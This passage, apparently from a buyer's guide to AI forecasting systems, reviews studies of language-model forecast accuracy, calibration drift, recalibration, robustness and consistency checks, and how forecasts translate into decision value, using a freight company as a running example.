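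*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports small calibration errors for many models on 1,367 live events in Prophet Arena. But Prophet Arena supplies the models with news and current market prices, so some of that calibration may come from the market.

A larger test from September 2026 covers several versions of the same models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without search or background information. The table shows their Brier scores on the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of these.

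| Model | Training cutoff (some estimated) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 |

For Opus, the researchers split the score into a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. As on KalshiBench, poor calibration worsened the model's score less than its limited ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. This would probably change with search, which gives a model more information.

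Li, Li and Cong say these questions fall after the cutoffs of all four Claude models, but their table lists three of those cutoffs as later than June 30. Sonnet 4.6's training data, for example, could include outcomes from the whole second half of 2025.

This matters less for the comparison between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, because only 51 questions resolved between their cutoffs, and any leaked answers would have helped the newer model. Opus 4.6 still scored 0.009 worse (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017). That is weak evidence of a decline, since it was one of five comparisons and the interval barely excludes zero, but the upgrade clearly did not bring a large improvement. On the 34 questions about geopolitics, the score rose from 0.102 to 0.229. The sample is small, but a foreign ministry would want to investigate that change before accepting the upgrade.

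### Four kinds of drift

A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated because base rates change, the same evidence starts to mean something different, the model's data sources change, or the supplier changes the model itself. Each cause calls for a different response.

A change in base rates is the easiest to correct. Suppose the freight company's model was calibrated in a period when 40% of strike threats led to a strike, and it now gives a threat a 60% chance. After a new labour agreement, only 10% of threats lead to a strike. If the evidence is as informative as before, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

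new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. The stated odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The base-rate odds were 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 and are now 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying the stated odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old gives 1.5 × 0.111/0.667 = 0.25, or a probability of 20%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same rule in terms of probabilities.

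| The model says | Correct probability after the change |
|---|---|
| 90% | 60% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% |

Every forecast needs its odds divided by six, though the change in percentage points varies. The order of the forecasts stays the same, so the model still ranks the most dangerous threats highest. But a company that reroutes ships when the uncorrected forecast reaches 30% would reroute far too many.

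"As informative as before" means that threats that lead to strikes still come with the same kinds of evidence as they used to, and so do threats that don't. The formula also assumes that the model has not already adjusted its forecasts. A language model that has read about the labour agreement may have lowered them, and applying the correction would then count the agreement twice.

Bayes' theorem doesn't help when the meaning of the evidence changes. Perhaps a strike ballot used to mean that a strike was likely, but unions now hold ballots routinely as a bargaining tactic. The overall share of threats that lead to strikes could stay at 40% while forecasts based on ballots become badly wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this kind of change as hard to adapt to, because the relationship between the evidence and the outcome has changed in an unknown way. The company needs new outcomes to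 learn how often ballots now lead to strikes.

Data sources can change without any change in the world. A newspaper may block the model's search tool, or a statistics office may redefine a series. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) cites studies of a similar problem in hospitals, where the calibration of clinical models worsened as measurement practices, patient populations and workflows changed. If the company records which sources the model used for each forecast, it can detect some of these changes before outcomes are known.

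Finally, the supplier may change the model or how it is delivered. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes product drift, where the supplier replaces or removes the model behind a name, from version drift, where the supplier keeps the same model but changes things like its safety filters or default settings. Requesting a fixed version does not prevent version drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August while another stayed exactly the same, although the researchers requested the same fixed version both times.

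An average can hide such changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that updates can raise a model's average accuracy while making some individual answers worse, and that no single signal reliably predicts which ones. The freight company should therefore record the version and date of each forecast, and repeat a fixed set of questions with the same background material every month. If the answers to these questions shift, the model or its settings have probably changed. (It should run each question several times, since answers also vary by chance.)

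There is also some evidence that models get worse as their training data ages. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found a clear decline in forecasting accuracy over time on questions generated from daily news. But this is the dataset on which a small, old model reached over 80% accuracy, so the decline may not be the same size on questions people would really ask.

### How skill changes over the life of a market

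A model's usefulness also depends on when the user asks. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, from just after opening to just before closing. The markets resolved between October 2025 and January 2026, with 30 each in politics, sport, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. Each model forecast every market with and without web search at each point, for 15,000 forecasts in all. The models did not see the market price. The Brier skill score compares their forecasts with that price, so a score above zero means that the model was more accurate than the market.

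| Model, with search | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

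Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none did from the halfway point on. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its authors call the results descriptive. With only 150 markets, an early lead of 0.085 or even 0.167 could be partly luck.

The skill score is relative to the market, and traders learn more as the outcome approaches, so a model's score can fall even if its forecasts improve. Suppose the market's Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.05 (invented figures). Opus 4.5's published skill scores, which fell from +0.167 to −0.829, would then mean that its own Brier score improved from 0.167 to 0.091, cutting its error by almost half. The study doesn't report the market's actual Brier score at each point, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in skill scores comes from more accurate market prices.

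Other research confirms that the market is a changing reference. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) finds, on 120 resolved markets, that prices become more informative as the outcome approaches. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyses 353 million trades and finds that price calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the trade size. Political prices, for example, tend to be too close to 50%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) finds that prices on sports contracts were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not in the last ten minutes. This late miscalibration should hardly affect TimeSeek, whose last forecast came about 21 hours before closing for a market of median length.

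The early results may overstate how well some models forecast. TimeSeek only required that each market resolve after the models' training cutoffs, the latest of which was October 2025. A market might open in July and close in November, so the training data of a model with an October cutoff could include events that traders in July did not know about. Opus 4.5 should have gained little from this, since Nel gives its cutoff as April 2025.

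The models did best when the market price was within ten points of 50%. Seven of the ten had positive skill scores in that range, and Opus 4.5 had the highest, at +0.301. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, all ten did much worse than the market. When Opus 4.5 disagreed with the price by more than 20 points, it won 81% of the 68 cases in the first range but only 20% of the 81 cases in the second. Each market can appear up to five times in these counts, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests. If a model disagrees with a price of 95%, the price is still probably more reliable.

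Search improved the overall skill score of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59, and helped most just before closing. It lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. Three of those were for Kimi K2, and another was for GPT-5.2, whose score fell from +0.125 to +0.085 just after opening. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Search helped every model on macroeconomics and sport but hurt seven of the ten on politics, where GPT-5.2's score fell from −0.005 without search to −0.484 with it. The researchers suggest that public web pages may lack the information that matters in politics. TimeSeek may also overstate the benefits of search, because it relied on date filters to keep out later information, and such filters often let some through. A buyer who plans to give a model search should test it with search on the buyer's own subject.

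### Recalibrating on recent outcomes

If a model's probabilities are consistently too high, too low or too extreme, users can correct them with its recent record. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the odds:

corrected odds = c × (stated odds)ᵃ

The user chooses a and c so that the corrected past forecasts fit their outcomes. If a is above 1, the correction pushes forecasts away from 50%, and if a is below 1, it pulls them closer. Changing c raises or lowers all the forecasts. The freight company's correction for a new base rate is the case where a = 1 and c = 1/6. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies Platt scaling to ForecastBench and also tries a version with a separate c for each of the nine question sources. That version might suit a company that asks about several subjects.

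A correction that works for one system may not work for another. *AIA Forecaster* set a to √3 (about 1.73), which turns a 70% forecast into 81%, and this improved its results on ForecastBench. An a of 2.27 would have worked slightly better, but the team avoided it for fear of fitting the correction too closely to one benchmark. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later tried Platt scaling on a GPT-5.1 system with search, and its Brier score got 1.7% worse on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Users should therefore test a correction on outcomes they did not use to fit it.

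Recalibration also barely improves discrimination, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration changed the resolution of seven models by at most 0.004. According to the paper, the method also requires representative past outcomes, which a user in a new field won't have.

A user needs fewer outcomes to detect a large error than a small one. Suppose the freight company's model gives each of 20 strike threats a 40% chance of leading to a strike, and only two do. If the forecasts were right and the threats independent, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing two or fewer strikes, so the company can tell that something has changed. But to check that events given a 70% chance happen between 65% and 75% of the time, the company would need about 320 outcomes for its 70% forecasts alone.

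*Winning by Peeking* (2026) shows that a few hundred outcomes can establish little about calibration. Its forecasting system learned a correction from 178 resolved Polymarket contracts, grouped into ten bins. In the bin with the largest gap, contracts priced at 25% on average came true only 12% of the time. But that bin had only 33 contracts, and the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that large in one of ten bins.

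Continuous monitoring is even more demanding. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates how long a calibration check stays valid by dividing the error a user can tolerate by the rate at which calibration drifts. If a medical system's calibration drifts by one percentage point a month and the hospital can tolerate an error of two points, the check expires after two months. The hospital would need about 3,100 new outcomes a month to keep it valid. The drift rate is an assumption, but few organisations could collect even a tenth of that many outcomes, so most can only hope to catch large errors.

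More recent outcomes are not always better for recalibration, either. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied predictions of ad clicks, whose outcomes are known almost immediately. For some models, the calibration error changed direction from one day to the next instead of growing steadily, as the researchers had expected it to. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped where the model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes did harm.

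Calibration takes longer to check when outcomes take months. If base rates change in January and the freight company asks five questions a month about events within the next six months, it won't have complete results for January's questions until July. By December, it will have complete results for only 30 questions asked since the change. The supplier may have replaced the model by then, and a correction for the old version may not fit the new one. The company can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same new questions before it switches.

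Using whatever results have arrived so far can also bias the correction. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that late outcomes delay an estimate without biasing it, unless their arrival depends on the model or on the outcome, as it often does in forecasting. Suppose the company asks whether each of 100 ports will have a strike within six months, and 30 do, at a steady rate. After three months, about 15 questions have resolved as Yes and none as No, because a question can't resolve as No before its deadline. Someone who recalibrated on the resolved questions would conclude that strikes always happen. The company should use only questions whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved early.

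### What a rolling benchmark can detect

A rolling benchmark, such as ForecastBench or FutureEval, keeps adding questions and collecting forecasts. It can detect all four kinds of drift, but only where its questions and systems resemble the user's.

| What changes | When a rolling benchmark captures it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | The change affects the benchmark's questions | A change in strikes at the ports the company uses |
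| Meaning of the evidence | The change affects the benchmark's questions | Unions in one country starting to hold ballots routinely |
| Data sources | The tested system uses the same search tool and data | A fault in the company's own shipping data |
| Model version | The operators test the new version, or keep testing the old one after its settings change | A change to the version or settings that only the company uses |

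Even a change that affects the benchmark's questions may not show in the published score. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, so if a change in the world makes every system worse on a set of data-series questions, the adjustment treats those questions as harder. This keeps the ranking fair but hides the shared decline. A long record can also hide a recent decline. A model with an average Brier score of 0.15 on 900 old questions and 0.25 on 100 new ones has an overall score of 0.16.

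*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that a model's recent results predict its future performance better than a pooled average of all its results. Buyers should therefore ask for unadjusted scores by month of forecast, with the base rate for each month. They need the base rate because a higher Brier score may only mean that the newer questions were closer to even odds.

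## Testing robustness to wording, repetition and bad sources

Even a recent, unadjusted score is an average over many questions, and it barely registers answers that change from one run to the next. Suppose a model's forecasts for one question vary at random around an average of m, with a standard deviation of s (roughly, their typical distance from m). Its expected Brier score on that question is

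(m − o)² + s²

where o is the outcome (1 or 0). Swings of 5 percentage points add only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the score. But the freight company reroutes ships when the chance of a strike reaches 30%. If the model's forecasts average 32% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one run in three will come out below 30%, and the ships will stay on course.

When a forecast is near a well-chosen decision threshold, both decisions work out about equally well on average, so an occasional reversal does little harm. Larger swings in the forecast can reverse decisions that should have been clear. A buyer can check for these swings by repeating a question, rewording it, comparing the answers to related questions, and changing the sources.

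### Asking the same question again

The buyer picks about 30 of their own questions and runs the complete system, including its search, five times on each. For each question, they calculate the standard deviation of the five forecasts. They also count the questions with forecasts on both sides of the threshold. If there are many, a single run is not a safe basis for a decision.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, did this with their own system, AuditForecast, on 50 Polymarket questions. With each of two OpenAI models, the standard deviation averaged about 4 points but was 10 points or more on two or three questions. AuditForecast may also be steadier than most systems, because it calculates a base probability and then multiplies the odds by a number for each piece of evidence, instead of letting the model pick a percentage after a discussion in prose.

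For other systems, how much averaging improves the score shows how much the runs vary. If forecasts vary between runs with standard deviation s, averaging n independent runs reduces the random part of the expected Brier score from s² to s²/n. On 498 ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.1182 for single forecasts and 0.1140 for the average of ten. The gain of 0.0042 should be nine-tenths of s², which makes s about 7 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues report a larger gain for their GPT-5.1 system with search, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies about 10.5 points. These estimates give more weight to the most unstable questions than Cao and colleagues' average does, so the three figures are not strictly comparable.

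A stability statistic can look reassuring even when repeated forecasts differ by several points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses and only 4% was between repeated calls. If a set of probability forecasts had the same split and a standard deviation of 25 points across all forecasts, the total variance would be 0.0625. Four percent of that is 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 5 points between repeated calls.

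Small variations between runs can matter more when an answer is reduced to yes or no. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed the same simulated data three times and reached a yes-or-no conclusion each time. For three of the models, two runs disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. For a fourth, Qwen3-32B, the published agreement rates imply that two runs disagreed about 47% of the time, nearly as often as two coin tosses would.

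In a test of automated grading, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a model's verdict changed between runs only when its average probability was within 10 percentage points of the 50% cutoff. A buyer could therefore save money by repeating only the forecasts near the threshold, provided the range repeated is wide enough to cover how much the system varies between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the range should extend at least 20 points on either side of the threshold.

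The buyer should also avoid doing all the runs in the same hour. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that answers to identical queries sent at different times may not come from the same distribution. But news also changes from day to day, so for runs on different days the buyer should save the documents from the first search and reuse them.

A system that fails this test may still be usable if the buyer averages several runs, although averaging can't remove an error that occurs in every run. For *AIA Forecaster*, most of the improvement came from the first five runs, with a modest further gain up to 15. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found, on 965 questions, that the median of five forecasts generally scored better than a single forecast.

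### Rewording the question

To test wording, the buyer writes two or three versions of a question with the same meaning, deadline and resolution criteria, plus one that asks about the opposite outcome. For example, the opposite of "Will dockers strike by June?" is "Will there be no dock strike by June?", and the model's probabilities for the two should add up to 100%.

The buyer should run each version several times before comparing them. Two runs of the same wording will differ by 10 points or more about 16% of the time if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and half the time if it is 10.5 points. With five runs of each version and a standard deviation of 5 points, a 10-point difference between the averages would almost never arise by chance, so it would show that the wording matters.

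Instructions added to a question can also affect accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 ForecastBench questions with 38 different prompts. One prompt simply asked for a percentage, and the others added instructions such as reasoning step by step or starting from the base rate. In the main analysis, none of the additions significantly improved accuracy, and two significantly reduced it. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened the average Brier score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one worsened it by 0.033. A second study with longer prompts and two reasoning models also found no reliable improvement.

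A model's average score can stay the same when a change of prompt alters its individual forecasts. Suppose two events both happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 70% and 50% with one prompt and 50% and 70% with another. The average Brier score is 0.17 both times, although each forecast moved by 20 percentage points.

Schoenegger and colleagues' figures suggest that changing a prompt can change the scores of individual forecasts while barely affecting the average. Adding an emotional appeal left the average Brier score unchanged to three decimal places, but the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.091. For comparison, moving a forecast from 50% to 60% improves its score by 0.09 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.11 if it doesn't. When the prompt asked the model to simulate a debate, the average improved by 0.008 and the standard deviation was 0.147.

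The researchers set the models to vary as little as possible between runs, but they ran each prompt only once per question, so part of this spread may be random. The models also date from 2024. The study gives a buyer good reason not to spend months polishing a prompt, but it doesn't show that changing the prompt of a system in use is safe. The buyer can measure how far a new prompt moves each forecast by using the same fixed set of questions that is used to detect a change of model.

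### Comparing answers to related questions

The simplest check of logical consistency is to ask a model for the probability of an event and of its opposite. Suppose it answers 60% and 50%, and would bet at those odds. A bettor could sell it one contract for 0.60 that pays 1 if the event happens, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.10 and pays out 1 either way, gaining 0.10.

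The model would also get a better total score by removing the inconsistency. Taking 5 points off each forecast gives 55% and 45%.

| Outcome | Total Brier score for 60% and 50% | Total Brier score for 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The total improves by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. If it does happen, the forecast for the event alone gets worse, because 60% was closer to the truth than 55%.

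*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a systematic test. They credit a 2023 paper by Fluri and colleagues with proposing such checks for language models. The test takes a set of forecasting questions, has a language model write logically related ones, and asks the forecaster each question separately. One measure of inconsistency is the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it, under a logarithmic betting rule that gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 60% and 50% for an event and its opposite add up to 10 points more than 100%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 10 points less, but the second pair gives the bettor more than five times the profit.

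The method doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so a buyer whose questions take two years to resolve can run it in an afternoon. To test whether consistency is related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues compared the two on resolved questions from forecasting platforms and news articles. The table shows results for six of the ten checks. A forecast set failed if it was at least as inconsistent as a pair of forecasts of 60% and 50%. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

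| Check | What it requires | Failures by o1-mini, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
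| Either event | "A or B" is at least as likely as each and no likelier than their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, while the simple opposite check correlated with it in the wrong direction on news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the best of ten correlations will look high partly by luck. More capable models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the ten checks combined.

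Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the opposite and paraphrase checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, its results on that check improved, but its accuracy and its results on other checks did not reliably improve. The freight company should therefore treat a failed check as a warning, but a pass as only weak evidence of accuracy.

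Newer systems still give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan and colleagues tested the GPT-5.1 system on 1,587 ForecastBench questions and several related questions for each. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared error). For sets of three or more alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the total was off by about 47 points. Averaging ten runs cut the error to about 11 points for opposites but only to 42 for the sets of alternatives. Random variation between runs therefore explains most of the error for opposites, but most of the error for sets of alternatives has some cause that persists across runs.

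The researchers then trained a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the written reasons behind them, and revise the forecasts together. They compared this model with simpler methods.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors on opposites and alternatives | Change in ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
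| Smallest adjustment that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

A model makes an ordering error when, for example, it gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. One of those forecasts must be wrong, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. Setting both to 45% would make them consistent but could make a correct forecast wrong. GPT-5.1 removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate.

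The trained model did best on accuracy, but its lead over the ten-run average could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The improvement in accuracy doesn't seem to come from consistency. The Brier score improved just as much (9.7%) when the researchers removed the consistency goal from the training, but only by 2.7% when they withheld the written reasons. The model had also trained on earlier ForecastBench questions, which a buyer's own questions may not resemble.

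The freight company can apply this test by asking the model for the chance of a strike within one, three and six months. The probabilities should never fall as the period gets longer. If they still fall after the company has averaged several runs, someone should read the reasons behind each forecast before anyone acts on it.

### Changing or removing the sources

Forecasting systems that search the web depend on the documents they find. To test this, the buyer saves the documents behind a forecast and reruns it with one of them missing, duplicated or replaced. The buyer then records how far the forecast moves and whether the written reasons mention the problem. A good system should still respond to its sources. For example, a union's official strike notice ought to move the forecast a long way. A system fails if one unconfirmed report moves the forecast across the threshold, or if it gives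 a confident answer without the documents it needs.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that a single fabricated news article changed models' forecasts. The models based their forecasts on the invented event and did not check it unprompted. When asked directly whether an article was fabricated, they flagged 92–100% of the false ones, but also 20–68% of genuine passages. They have no way to verify events after their training, so they cannot reliably tell real news from invented news.

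Filtering out the articles that the models flag as suspicious would therefore help little. Suppose one article in 100 is false, and the model flags 46% of genuine passages, the average in the study. Out of every 100 articles, it would probably flag the false one and about 46 genuine ones. For expensive decisions, the company would do better to have a person check with the union or port authority that the event the decision depends on has really happened.

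Several articles can also repeat one report. *The Corroboration Illusion*, a 2026 paper, argues that more news can make forecasts less accurate, and one of its prompts includes a reminder that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. Cao and colleagues found that AuditForecast merged overlapping evidence in 43% of the events they evaluated. When they switched off this step, the system adjusted its forecasts for those events further, and its Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. The buyer can check for double counting by adding a second article that only repeats the first, which should hardly change the forecast.

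Missing sources can harm forecasts more than bad ones. *AIA Forecaster* describes a live test on 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days. The system's Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The sample is small, and recent news matters more than usual when questions close so soon. On the older ForecastBench questions, removing search raised the score only from 0.1140 to 0.1230. If a supplier quoted only the ForecastBench comparison, readers could conclude that a search failure would barely affect accuracy.

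The buyer should run this test on live questions, because search can reveal the outcomes of past ones. Results may also differ by subject, as they did in TimeSeek, where search worsened most models' forecasts on politics. If the system does much worse without search, it should report an error when a search fails instead of forecasting without search results.

### When no forecast arrives

Sometimes a forecast is missing because the model refuses to answer or the service is down. In Schoenegger and colleagues' first study, the share of missing forecasts ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.3% for GPT-4o. Of the 419 missing forecasts, 38% came from a single prompt, which told the models not to answer questions they thought they couldn't forecast.

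ForecastBench fills in 50% for a missing forecast, which scores 0.25. If a model averages 0.15 on the questions it answers but skips 4% of all questions, its overall score rises only to 0.154. But if the freight company's software filled in 50%, every outage would send ships on a detour, because 50% is above the 30% threshold. Filling in zero would instead send ships into strikes. The company therefore needs to decide in advance what happens when no forecast arrives. For example, it could use the last valid forecast for a day and then pass the decision to a person.

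An answer that looks normal but is badly wrong is harder to handle. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same data-analysis task 20 times. Three of the programs failed to run. Eight of the others did about as well as middling entries from human experts, but five produced extreme errors, two of them more than 100 billion times the normal spread of the data. The task was not forecasting, but a forecasting system that writes its own code could fail in the same way. The company would notice a crash, but would need limits on plausible answers, like the one for infection forecasts, to catch the worst errors.

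## Measuring whether forecasts improve decisions

Consistent, well-calibrated forecasts are worth paying for only if they lead to better decisions. To find out whether they do, a buyer needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost and loss rule

Suppose protection against an event costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs p × L on average. Protection is therefore worth buying when p × L is greater than C, or

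p > C / L

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) gives the same rule for users of weather forecasts. The freight company's 30% threshold is right if rerouting a ship costs $30,000 and prevents a loss of $100,000. L includes only the loss that protection prevents, so if rerouting would prevent only half of the $100,000 loss, the threshold rises to 60%.

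A user can lose more money by relying on the forecaster with the better Brier score. Suppose the company can book a backup truck for $10, which prevents a $100 loss if the usual delivery fails. It should book one whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. Forecasters A and B each assess the same 100 deliveries, which fall into four groups of 25.

| True failure rate | Failures | A's forecast | A's Brier score | Cost with A | B's forecast | B's Brier score | Cost with B |
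|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 80% | 0.160 | $250 | 50% | 0.250 | $250 |
| 20% | 5 | 20% | 0.160 | $250 | 50% | 0.250 | $250 |
| 16% | 4 | 8% | 0.141 | $400 | 16% | 0.134 | $250 |
| 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.006 | $0 | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| All | 29 | | 0.117 | $900 | | 0.159 | $750 |

In the first two rows, every forecast is above the 10% threshold, so the company books 50 trucks for $500 whichever forecaster it uses. For the other 50 deliveries, A's forecasts are all 8%, so the company books no trucks and loses $100 on each of four failures. With B, it spends $250 on trucks for the 25 risky deliveries in that half and books none for the safe ones.

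Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A scores better because A can distinguish an 80% risk from a 20% one, but the company would book a truck in either case. B can distinguish a 16% risk from a 0% one, and the company would book a truck only at 16%.

Weather researchers express such savings as relative economic value. They subtract the cost of following a forecast from the cost of the cheapest policy that needs no forecast, then divide the result by what a perfect forecast would save. In this example, the cheapest policy without a forecast is to book a truck for every delivery, which costs $1,000, compared with $2,900 for never booking. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to $290. Following A's forecasts costs $900, so A's relative economic value is (1,000 − 900)/(1,000 − 290), or 14%. B's is 35%.

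The result depends on the price of the truck.

| Price of a backup truck | Threshold | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5% | $500 | $375 |
| $10 | 10% | $900 | $750 |
| $30 | 30% | $1,650 | $1,900 |
| $60 | 60% | $2,400 | $2,900 |

Real forecasts show similar reversals. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI weather model with the European weather centre's conventional one on forecasts for 2021. At 15 days ahead, the two had similar CRPS results for temperature. They then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Costs with the AI model were up to 15% lower for hardy crops but up to 11% higher for crops that mild cold would damage. These are the largest differences across a range of invented cost functions, so a typical farmer would see smaller ones. When they simulated wind farms choosing among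 11 levels of output, costs hardly differed between the two models. The researchers suggest this is because the decision, like the CRPS, depends on the whole range of the forecast.

A forecast can also have no value for some users. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), day-ahead forecasts of unusually strong wind were useful only to users whose threshold for taking precautions was between 4% and 25%. Other users would have done at least as well by always taking precautions or never taking them.

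### Forecast Workflow Bench

Many decisions are about how much to buy, not whether to act. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested language models on 1,251 such decisions, using real data on American electricity demand and London cycle hire. A model received two weeks of hourly demand data and set the capacity for each three-hour block of a day that began one or seven days later. A simulated contract charged 0.3 for each unit of unused capacity and between 1 and 2 for each unit of unmet demand, depending on the hour.

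By the same threshold rule, one more unit of capacity is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 0.3/(0.3 + w), where w is the charge for unmet demand. The threshold is 23% when w is 1 and 13% when w is 2. Ignoring the contract's limits on how fast capacity may change, a planner therefore needs good forecasts of the 77th to 87th percentiles of demand, not just the average.

The language models could plan from past demand for free or buy forecasts from three specialised statistical models at prices based on computing time. The combined score gives equal weight to the avoidable loss and the share of the forecast budget spent.

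| Planner | Decision loss | Forecast budget spent | Combined score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of demand | 0.268 | none | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.304 | 2.5% | 0.40 |
| Past demand at the same hour | 0.317 | none | 0.51 |
| Always buys the cheapest model's forecast | 0.309 | 34% | 0.60 |
| Always buys from Chronos-2, a larger model | 0.305 | 96% | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning, the best local model | 0.365 | 1% | 1.05 |

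Bought forecasts improved decisions when a fixed program used them. Chronos-2 removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss left by the free method, but the improvement wasn't worth the prices charged.

The language models that Nagashima ran locally did not clearly benefit from the same forecasts. Across eight configurations tested with and without the forecasts, access never significantly improved the combined score, and it significantly worsened the score in two. Some of the harm came from models failing to submit a valid plan. In one case, Gemma 4 12B spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day it was planning for, then submitted a free plan.

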